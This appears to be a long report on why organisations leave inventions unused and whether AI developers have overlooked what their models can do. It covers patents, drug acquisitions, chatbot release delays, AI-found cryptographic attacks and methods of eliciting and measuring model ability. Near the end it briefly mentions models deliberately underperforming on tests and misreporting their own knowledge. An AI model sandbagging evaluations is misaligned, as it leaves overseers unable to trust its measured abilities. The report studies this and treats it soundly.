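The choice of cases would mislead even a reader with no hindsight bias. Suppose a laboratory has 200 projects, of which 4 would prove transformative. It can't tell in advance which, but its screening passes 3 of the 4, along with 5% of the other 196. It therefore backs about 13 projects (3 + 9.8) and shelves the other 187, one of which would have been transformative.

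This screen is good, because about 23% of the projects it passes are transformative, compared with 2% of all the projects. A laboratory that picked 13 projects at random would find only about a quarter of a winner on average. Yet people will remember the shelved winner, especially if another company later makes a fortune from it, and a hundred laboratories like this one would produce a hundred such stories.

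To catch the fourth winner, the laboratory would have to loosen its screen. If that meant passing 30% of the other projects, it would back about 63 projects instead of 13. At £1 million each, the 50 extra projects would cost £50 million, so the fourth winner would have to be worth more than that. Shelving that winner counts as underuse only if looking harder was worthwhile at the time, for example because a cheap test, like the mouse experiment Fleming never ran, would have singled it out.

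Judging the laboratory fairly requires a list of all 200 projects, including the forgotten ones. Researchers have assembled partial lists like this for patents, drugs and consumer products.

### Patents that nobody uses

*Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of the PatVal-EU survey, which asked inventors what had become of their patents. The researchers contacted the inventors of 27,531 European patents from six countries, nearly all first filed between 1993 and 1997, and received answers about 9,017. When the survey took place, in 2003 and 2004, the owners of about 36% of the patents were neither using nor licensing them. Roughly half of these (18.7% of the total) were meant to block competitors. The rest (17.4%) were "sleeping", meaning that they were not used for blocking either.

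The unused share depended heavily on who employed the inventor. In the table, small companies have fewer than 100 employees and large ones more than 250.

| Inventor's employer | Unused, blocking competitors | Unused, sleeping | Total unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 21.7% | 19.1% | 40.8% |
| Medium-sized company | 13.9% | 10.3% | 24.2% |
| Small company | 9.6% | 8.8% | 18.4% |
| University | 13.8% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
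| Public research institution | 10.9% | 34.1% | 45.0% |

A company may have good reason to leave a patent unused. A blocking patent may be worth more to its owner unused, and many patents are worth little to anyone. The inventors valued about 68% of the patents at less than €1 million and only 7.2% at more than €10 million. Specialised staff make each additional patent cheaper for large companies, so they patent more minor inventions.

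If sleeping patents were as valuable as the rest, about 1.3% of all patents (7.2% of 17.4%) would be both sleeping and worth more than €10 million. The true share is probably lower, because owners have more reason to use a valuable patent. Inventors' valuations also tend to be slightly generous. For 354 French patents valued by both an inventor and a manager, the inventors' figures were a little higher.

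*Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) reports a later survey of patent applications first filed between 2003 and 2005 by inventors in Europe, Israel, the United States and Japan. Among companies' patents, 26.3% were unused and meant to block competitors, and 13.1% were sleeping. Comparing the two surveys does not show a trend, because the second included pending applications and its analysis left out universities. But the later figures suggest that the earlier result was not peculiar to six European countries in the 1990s. Torrisi and colleagues note that a patent may be sleeping because the invention is hard to turn into a product, because nobody wants to license it, or because its owner is waiting for a better moment.

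### Buying a rival's project to stop it

Companies can also shelve technology they have bought. Questcor had an American monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it.

In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for this pattern in more than 16,000 drug projects started by over 4,000 companies across about 25 years. Projects acquired by a company that already had an overlapping drug or project (one for the same kind of condition that worked in the same way) were 23.4% less likely to continue in development than projects acquired by other companies.

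Before the sale, the two groups of projects had progressed at similar rates, so the buyers had probably not just picked up drugs that were already failing. The difference also appeared when the acquired company had only one drug, so it did not arise merely from buyers keeping the best of several projects. It was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors and a patent far from expiring, which is where the replacement effect should be strongest.

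Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions, or 46 to 63 a year, were made to stop a competing drug. They inferred the motive from what happened to the projects, since companies rarely announce it. A project that stops in development might have failed anyway, so the estimate doesn't measure how many medicines were lost. The total effect on innovation is unclear, because the prospect of selling to a large company may encourage people to start drug projects.

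### Established companies and newcomers

Stories like that of Xerox suggest that established companies rarely bring out radically new products. Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, checked this for consumer durables and office products. They identified 93 major innovations since 1850 in categories that sold more than a million units in 1994. They found reliable data on 64 and classed 53 of those as radical. A radical product had to average at least 5 out of 9 in three experts' ratings, both for how much its technology differed from that of earlier products and for how much more it offered customers.

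Newcomers introduced 53% of the radical products, and companies that already sold the previous generation introduced 47%. The established companies' share rose from 27% before the Second World War to 74% after it. Companies with more than 2,500 employees introduced 42% of all the radical products, although they never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers.

The percentages imply that only about 23 of the products date from after the war, so the later figure is imprecise. The sample also includes only products that reached the market, in categories that sold well. The study therefore shows who launched each product first, but not how many other companies could have done so and did not. For example, Hattori-Seiko, an established watchmaker, launched the first quartz watch, while a leading Swiss watchmaker adopted quartz so late that its position had already weakened.

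Christensen's theory of disruption predicts that established companies will fail even when they could have responded to a new technology. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested how well his own examples fit, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They surveyed and interviewed about 80 experts on 77 cases from two of his books, one of them written with Michael Raynor. They asked whether each case had four features that the theory describes:

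| Feature | Cases that had it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Established companies were able to respond to the new technology | 47 |
| Established companies floundered because of it | 48 |

Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four features. The important cases for underuse are those in which established companies could have responded but floundered anyway. Established companies could have responded in 47 cases and floundered in 48, so between 18 and 47 cases must have had both features. Even this range may overstate underuse, because a company that was able to respond might still have lost money by doing so.

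*The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later account of the same study, points out that the sample favoured the theory because the theory's supporters had chosen the cases to illustrate it. The experts also knew how each case had ended, which could have affected their answers.

A prediction made in advance avoids that problem. In the 1990s Christensen and a co-author warned that disk-drive makers were ignoring 1.8-inch drives just as their predecessors had ignored earlier small drives. A marketing executive at Conner Peripherals disagreed publicly, and they told him he was making the mistake they had described. By 2015 larger drives dominated the industry and nobody made the 1.8-inch size. If the smaller drives had won, the companies that ignored them would probably have become another well-known example of neglect.

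### Who builds on a breakthrough

Connaughton (2021), in *The Development and Exploitation of Breakthrough Inventions*, examined what companies did with their own important inventions. A computer program sorted the summaries of 5.5 million American patents into topics by their wording. Connaughton treated the first patent on a new topic as a breakthrough if enough patents followed it. This produced 1,644 breakthroughs from 357 publicly traded companies. He matched each one with three ordinary patents from the same company, then counted how many of the company's own patents cited each invention within 15 years.

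Older companies did better at following up their breakthroughs, but larger companies did worse. Other things being equal, a company that had been listed for 47 years produced about 35% more follow-on patents from a breakthrough than one listed for four years. Companies with annual sales of around $100 million produced 75% more follow-on patents from their breakthroughs than from their ordinary inventions, while those with sales of around $100 billion produced about the same number from each. General Motors, for example, patented a way of combining metal and ceramic parts that later patents cited more than 140 times, but none of those patents were its own.

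This study is some of the best evidence that large companies fail to concentrate on their most important inventions. However, a follow-on patent is not a product, and a company may reasonably leave an invention to others if its own business has no use for it. The study also leaves out start-ups that never went public, so it cannot compare them with established companies.

### Capabilities that nobody recognised

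All these studies begin with something that somebody noticed. An inventor has to see that an invention is worth patenting, and a company has to start a drug project before another can buy it. Even the values in the PatVal survey depend on what the inventor knew. An inventor who did not know what a patent could do would have given it a low value, even if it was a valuable patent that had been neglected.

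Rediscovery reveals only the part of what people missed that someone later finds. An organisation could look for the rest by reviving a random sample of its rejected projects, but this would be expensive because few of them are valuable. If the laboratory with 187 shelved projects revived 20 at random, it would have only about an 11% chance of including the one winner.

Nobody can therefore give an overall rate of underuse. The figures do suggest that organisations often leave inventions unused, but few of those inventions are known to be valuable ones their owners neglected. More than a third of patents in the European survey were unused, but probably not much more than 1% were both sleeping and worth over €10 million. In the drug industry, the only one where researchers have measured deliberate shelving well, it happens in roughly one in every 14 to 19 acquisitions.

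The risk of underuse appears greatest in large companies that have a profitable product and few competitors. Universities and public research institutions are also exposed, probably because they often lack the means to turn an invention into a product. Age alone does not seem to increase the risk. A company at high risk can still innovate a lot, since a large company with many inventions can launch more radical products than its rivals and also leave more good ideas unused.

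## Have AI developers overlooked what their own models could do?

Since 2017, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each had a model with a valuable ability that they made little use of at first. The delays ranged from weeks to about three years. AI developers have left a fairly detailed record of what their models could do and when.

### Google's chatbots

In June 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. A transformer compares all the words of a passage with one another at once instead of reading them in order, so developers can spread its training over many chips. By October 2019 Google's search engine was using a transformer called BERT to interpret queries, but the company held back from releasing a chatbot that anyone could use.

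Google had a chatbot, Meena, in January 2020. Meena scored 79% on a measure of how often its replies were sensible and specific, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best rival chatbot. Its developers declined to release a demonstration, citing safety and bias. A more capable chatbot, LaMDA, followed in 2021. Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on Meena, and Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, pressed Google to release their work. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives refused because the work did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. By the end of 2023, the transformer's other seven inventors had also left Google.

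OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Entrepreneur, an employee at a Google staff meeting soon afterwards asked whether keeping LaMDA from the public had been a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* describes a worry that the system would give plausible but badly wrong answers. Executives also feared that such mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products, according to Gizmodo.

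Google had commercial reasons for caution as well. John Hennessy, the chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost about ten times as much as an ordinary search. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022, so losing 2% of it would have cost more than $3 billion a year. Nobody at the staff meeting is reported to have cited search revenue as a reason, so its role in Google's caution is an inference.

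The timing gives some support to that inference. Google announced its chatbot Bard, built on LaMDA, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared. LaMDA still tended to make mistakes. An advertisement showed Bard making a false statement about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The main change in those ten weeks was that Google now had a rival. But reputation could explain the timing too, because a chatbot that made mistakes was less embarrassing once millions of people had seen ChatGPT make them. Google also tried to stop people from confusing Bard with its search engine, telling staff in March that Bard was not search, as Mollman (2023) reported.

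Meta's experience in 2022 made Google's caution look sensible at the time. In August, Meta opened a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to the American public, and few people took much interest. In November it released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew the public version within three days because it produced convincing nonsense. After these launches, a manager at Google could reasonably have expected a public chatbot to attract few users and cause a lot of embarrassment.

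A small trial would have been easier to justify than a full launch. Google began one in August 2022, when it let people who signed up try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations. It could have run a trial with Meena two years earlier and allowed open conversation. By the definition used for penicillin, Google underused its chatbots by not doing so. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, was harsher in December 2025, when he said the company had invested too little in the transformer and had been too afraid of chatbots saying foolish things. By then, though, he knew how ChatGPT had turned out.

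### ChatGPT and the first Claude

OpenAI had no search business to protect, and since 2020 it had been selling programmers access to its language models for use in their own software. It made ChatGPT by giving a model from the GPT-3.5 family further training in conversation, then put it on a free web page. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the same basic models had been available to programmers for almost a year before ChatGPT's release.

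A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) says the company was "shocked by how quickly it was adopted". OpenAI knew roughly what its model could do, but had not realised how many people would want to talk to it. Outside programmers had the same opportunity, and none of them built a chatbot that caught on in the same way. GCHQ made a similar mistake when it developed public-key encryption without realising how many people would want to use it.

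OpenAI's lapse was much shorter. The company ended it by releasing ChatGPT as a "research preview" to see how people would use it. The avoidable delay was probably a matter of months, because OpenAI spent some of the preceding year on the conversational training that made the model easier to use.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, deliberately delayed the public release of its chatbot, Claude. In March 2023, the month it opened Claude to customers, the company explained that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Time magazine later reported that the company had feared setting off a race between developers.

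Anthropic's decision to wait was commercially expensive, since it left OpenAI to become the best-known name in the field. It also did little to prevent a race, which ChatGPT started before the end of the year. Waiting helped only as long as the other side waited too, as with the foil strips that Britain and Germany both held back, and Anthropic had no agreement with OpenAI. But the choice was reasonable in the summer of 2022. Even OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to start a race, so Anthropic could hardly have known that one would begin so soon.

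### 4,000 mathematics problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (a model working in a loop with tools).

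According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of all the problems it tried. One manuscript proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver next to the line where the real part is 1.

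According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computation costs $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost far more.

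About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

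Some people thought OpenAI should not have used the model this way. An advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped to assemble, had asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. Critics worried that such work puts results ahead of understanding. OpenAI replied that it needed these tests to develop better tools for researchers. People in a field may therefore welcome restraint that a developer would consider underuse.

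### New ability or the first proper attempt?

The October model may have been able to do things that no earlier model could. Or earlier models might have solved many of the same problems if someone had given them 4,000 to try. Only the second explanation would mean that OpenAI had overlooked something.

Models had improved during the year. In February OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not published. OpenAI (2026) thought at least five of the model's ten attempts were probably correct, but its staff had guided the model by hand. By July the company believed a newer model could handle such questions with a simple prompting strategy, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*.

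In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) quotes the company's description of the model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released. The proof took about 10,000 agents 88 hours and cost millions of dollars, perhaps more than the whole October run. OpenAI's October post links to the Navier–Stokes announcement when it mentions its model, so the same model appears to have produced both results.

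OpenAI had also been looking for such results for months. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in May a general-purpose model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, while OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of his problems. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. The newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* gives OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation.

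That is $200 per problem, within the range that Leech and colleagues give for October. So an early version of Astra was already solving hard problems cheaply in August, and it could probably have solved some of October's 372. It is unclear how many, because the ten problems were selected and so don't provide a success rate to compare with October's.

OpenAI could test whether the August model was already capable of the October results by giving it a random 400 of the 4,000 problems, with the same prompts and computing budget. It would have to work without web search, because the answers are now online. The October model would have made progress on about 37 of the 400. If the August model made progress on 15, roughly 40% of the October results could have come earlier, had someone asked. If it made progress on only one, nearly all of them required the newer model. At the same rates, the test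 would cost between $40,000 and $400,000.

Outsiders already make a smaller comparison. The research organisation Epoch AI runs new models on a set of open problems, four times each, with up to a million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts would fail all four about 66% of the time. The token limit may also be too low, since Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model could not have solved the problem.

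On the present evidence, new ability probably explains most of the October results. The February model needed a lot of help with ten questions, while the October model usually needed a single prompt. OpenAI also had good reason to check its results before announcing them, because in October 2025 its staff had wrongly credited GPT-5 with solving several open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

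### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to be secure even against quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a much faster attack on it. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

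HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognising a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, after someone has disguised it. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if they could find one efficiently. They had not settled whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice, and Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

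The researcher running the experiment knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Most of the human advice was about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one of them rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. In similar work on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, the first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find. A less persistent researcher would have recorded a failure at that point, but this one told the model to keep looking for new ideas, and it eventually found a faster attack on a weakened version of the cipher.

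Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic published the card in April, when it gave a few partners access to the model. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, 14 to 18 weeks after internal use began, and told the public on 28 July. The attack itself took about a week. The ability therefore went unnoticed for at most four months, and probably less, because the researchers also needed time to check and write up the result.

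The main in-house security tests in the April system card measured how well the model solved set hacking challenges and found or exploited software flaws. Finding a new mathematical weakness in a cipher is a different task, which is one reason nobody saw this ability sooner. Anthropic later helped academics build a test for it, CryptanalysisBench. After the first successes, the company looked for more and quickly found them. Mythos Preview broke a version of the cipher LEA, reduced from 24 rounds of scrambling to 13, in under an hour on a desktop computer.

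Anthropic says that only a year before these results, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. The ability was new, and the company found it fairly soon after it appeared, so the results don't mean that AI companies had left code-breaking models unused for years.

Checking the results was harder than producing them. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key. The AES attack would need far too much data for anyone to run it, so two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Anthropic writes that "we are reaching the limits of our own knowledge". An AI developer evidently needs absorptive capacity for its own model's discoveries as well as for outside research. In this case the missing knowledge was in cryptography, and Anthropic could have hired people who had it.

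### How close is the comparison with earlier companies?

The table gives the approximate delay in each case. For the two 2026 results, the delay runs from the first known use of the model to when the developer first told outsiders.

| Case | Available by | Released or disclosed | Delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbots | January 2020 | March 2023 | 38 months | Fear of errors, probably with a wish to protect search |
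| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models | Early 2022 | November 2022 | Under a year | Demand that nobody had noticed |
| Anthropic's first Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | About a year | Deliberate withholding |
| OpenAI's mathematics results | 8 September 2026 | 6 October 2026 | At least 4 weeks | Time to run and check |
| The attack on HAWK | 24 February 2026 | June 2026 | 3 to 4 months | An untried field, then checking |

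Google acted much faster than Xerox, though the two are often compared because both invented something important and then lost the inventors. Xerox needed almost eight years to answer its rivals' small copiers. Google had transformers in its search engine within about two years, and it had the skill and staff to build a chatbot, which it announced ten weeks after ChatGPT.

AT&T, which shelved its answering machine, is a closer match to Google. Both companies worried that a new product would hurt a very profitable old one. But AT&T could keep other companies' machines off its lines, whereas Google had published the transformer and could not stop anyone from using it. Holding back was therefore riskier for Google, and it did so only until a rival appeared.

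The 2026 cases fit the historical pattern less well. OpenAI was already testing its models on open problems, and the four weeks before its October release look like ordinary development time. The HAWK attack is more like the test Fleming never ran, of penicillin in infected mice, since both experiments were affordable and the materials were available. But Anthropic ran its experiment within months, while other scientists ran the mouse test only after more than a decade.

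Still, a few months is long enough for a developer to replace an AI model. Before Anthropic published the HAWK result, it had already introduced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the successors to Mythos Preview, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as setting new records in several areas. Developers that replace their models this quickly may never try some of them in fields that their standard tests leave out.

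## How much can a finished model do that its tests do not show?

The same model may get a problem wrong when it has to answer immediately and right when it can write out its working first. Fine-tuning (brief further training on a particular kind of task), repeated attempts, and better prompts, tools and scaffolds can also raise its score. These methods usually cost far less than training a new model.

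### How elicitation raises a score

A language model produces text one token at a time, predicting each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. If the prompt leaves the task unclear, the model may do a slightly different task or answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. A few solved examples in the prompt can fix this without teaching the model anything about the subject.

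Reasoning at length helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer a six-step problem immediately, it must fit all six steps into the computation for the first token of the answer. If it writes the steps out, it can use the result of each one to work out the next.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google measured this effect in 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Google's model PaLM school-level word problems, each preceded by eight solved examples. PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples showed only the final answers, and 56.9% when the same examples also showed the working. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar gain that year without examples, by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. This raised an OpenAI model's score on the same set of problems from 10.4%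 to 40.7%.

Much smaller models gained little or nothing from Wei's worked examples, so the examples probably brought out an ability that PaLM already had. Developers now train most frontier models to reason at length by default. Telling such a model to think step by step helps less than it did in 2022, but a tester who switches the reasoning off can get much lower scores.

Tools let a model avoid work it does badly. A model that often gets long multiplications wrong can write and run a line of code instead. A scaffold also lets the model recover from a mistake that would otherwise end the attempt, and work on tasks too long to take in at once. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI programming between April and December 2025 came from two scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rather than from better models. Users certainly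 noticed a change, but it is hard to separate the effect of the scaffolds from that of the models, because the most celebrated improvement came when Anthropic released a new model and a major Claude Code update together.

Fine-tuning can teach a model the format of a task, make it use a tool more reliably or stop it from refusing. It takes far less computation than the original training, but it still changes the numbers inside the model, so a gain from fine-tuning is weaker evidence of latent ability than a gain from a better prompt.

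In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues compared the gains from such techniques by estimating how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without them. For example, if a search tool raises a model's score on a test from 40% to 55%, and a model trained with ten times as much computation scores 55% without the tool, then the tool is worth a tenfold increase in training computation on that test. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

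These figures do not multiply together, because two techniques may correct the same mistakes. Each figure applies only to the test on which it was measured, and researchers mostly publish techniques that worked. Even so, the estimates show that a developer in 2023 could have matched a larger model's score with the model it already had, several years before ordinary cost reductions would have made the larger model affordable.

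### Many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is one minus the chance that they all fail:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The formula overstates ability when attempts are correlated. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 problems once and solves one. It may have a 1% chance on every problem, in which case 300 attempts at each would solve about 95 of them. Or it may always solve that one problem and never the others, in which case more attempts would add nothing. The 1% score is consistent with both, so testers have to repeat the problems and record how often the model solves each one.

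A correct answer is also of little use if nobody can recognise it. At a success rate of 1%, 300 attempts produce about 3 right answers and 297 wrong ones, so picking one at random is no better than making a single attempt. Checking the answers helps, but even a check that accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones will pass about three of each, so about half the accepted answers will still be wrong.

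A tester who can't check answers can take the one the model gives most often. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues tried this with PaLM in 2022, and its score on the word problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. But the method works only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, which is unlikely for a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts. The formula is therefore most accurate for tasks like breaking a cipher, where anyone can try the recovered key, and is a poor guide to medical advice, since a patient can't try 300 treatments and keep the best.

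### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

A model may fail a question because it never learned the answer, or because the question does not bring out what it learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these causes. The team, from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 language models each question eight times.

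To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appeared. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact, without reasoning first. If it was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored in the model's numbers. They then removed the passage and asked four questions about the same fact, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name the band when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as known only if the model answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

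Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. It also made the models' answers more consistent, so the gain did not come merely from trying a wider variety of answers.

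Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reverse questions were also harder, except when the models could choose from a list of answers, so they could often recognise an answer they could not produce.

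Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it succeeded at least once in two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passed all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66% of the time. The definitions don't explain the gain from reasoning, because the models were asked the same four questions with and without it. Still, the questions covered single facts from an encyclopedia, and the percentages may be quite different for skills such as programming.

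A larger model can have more hidden knowledge than a smaller one. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models had 27 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) as the smallest. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, but the share that models encoded and could not recall, even with reasoning, grew to as much as 33%.

### Models' estimates of themselves

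Models can misreport what they know, which limits how much work testers can save by asking them. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. On a controlled set of these facts, GPT-5 gave the right answer 76% of the time but claimed to know only 38%. It was right about 61% of the facts it said it did not know, when guessing would have given about 27%. Models also sometimes claimed to know about events up to seven quarters after their measured knowledge ended.

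In December 2026, Alexandre Variengien asked recent Claude and OpenAI models to estimate their own general ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine results from many tests into one number. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports that recent models underestimated themselves, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and the much less capable Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. When their instructions did not name them, the models could identify their company's model family but not which model they were.

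Variengien then let the models search the web and run code to test themselves, and their self-estimates barely changed. When they did change, it was mostly because a model worked out when its training data ended and concluded that it must be a later release. He suggests that models form their idea of themselves from training text about older AI systems, and don't remember the hard tasks they solved in training. These were quick experiments, and he presents the explanation as a belief rather than a finding. The explanation would fit Anthropic's first runs on the cipher AES, in which the model gave up too soon, but nobody has shown that low self-estimates caused this.

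*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model tested was overconfident when predicting whether it would succeed at particular tasks. Most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance, but several became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result above, because a model can be overconfident about a particular task and still rate itself about as capable as its predecessors. Testers therefore have to measure ability by setting tasks. Even then, a model may underperform deliberately, although METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged this unlikely for GPT-5 after an AI-assisted review of its reasoning.

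### Why ability is getting harder to measure

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is best known for measuring time horizons. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and how often a model succeeds at each. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

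This works well when the model fails many of the longer tasks. When it solves nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, and a few results can move the crossing a long way. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the task set had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated the human times for these instead of measuring them.

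ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowance for errors in those human times. If the recorded times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so METR's evidence about the speed of progress is firmer than its figure for any one model.

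The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

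On 20 November 2026 METR published an update on public models' ability to speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

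In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Strong models can still fail longer tasks, but these tasks are expensive to make, and someone has to spend days or weeks on each to establish how long it takes a human. Open-ended tasks have the further problem that no program can mark them, so experts have to read each answer. The experts may disagree, and there will be few answers to compare. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

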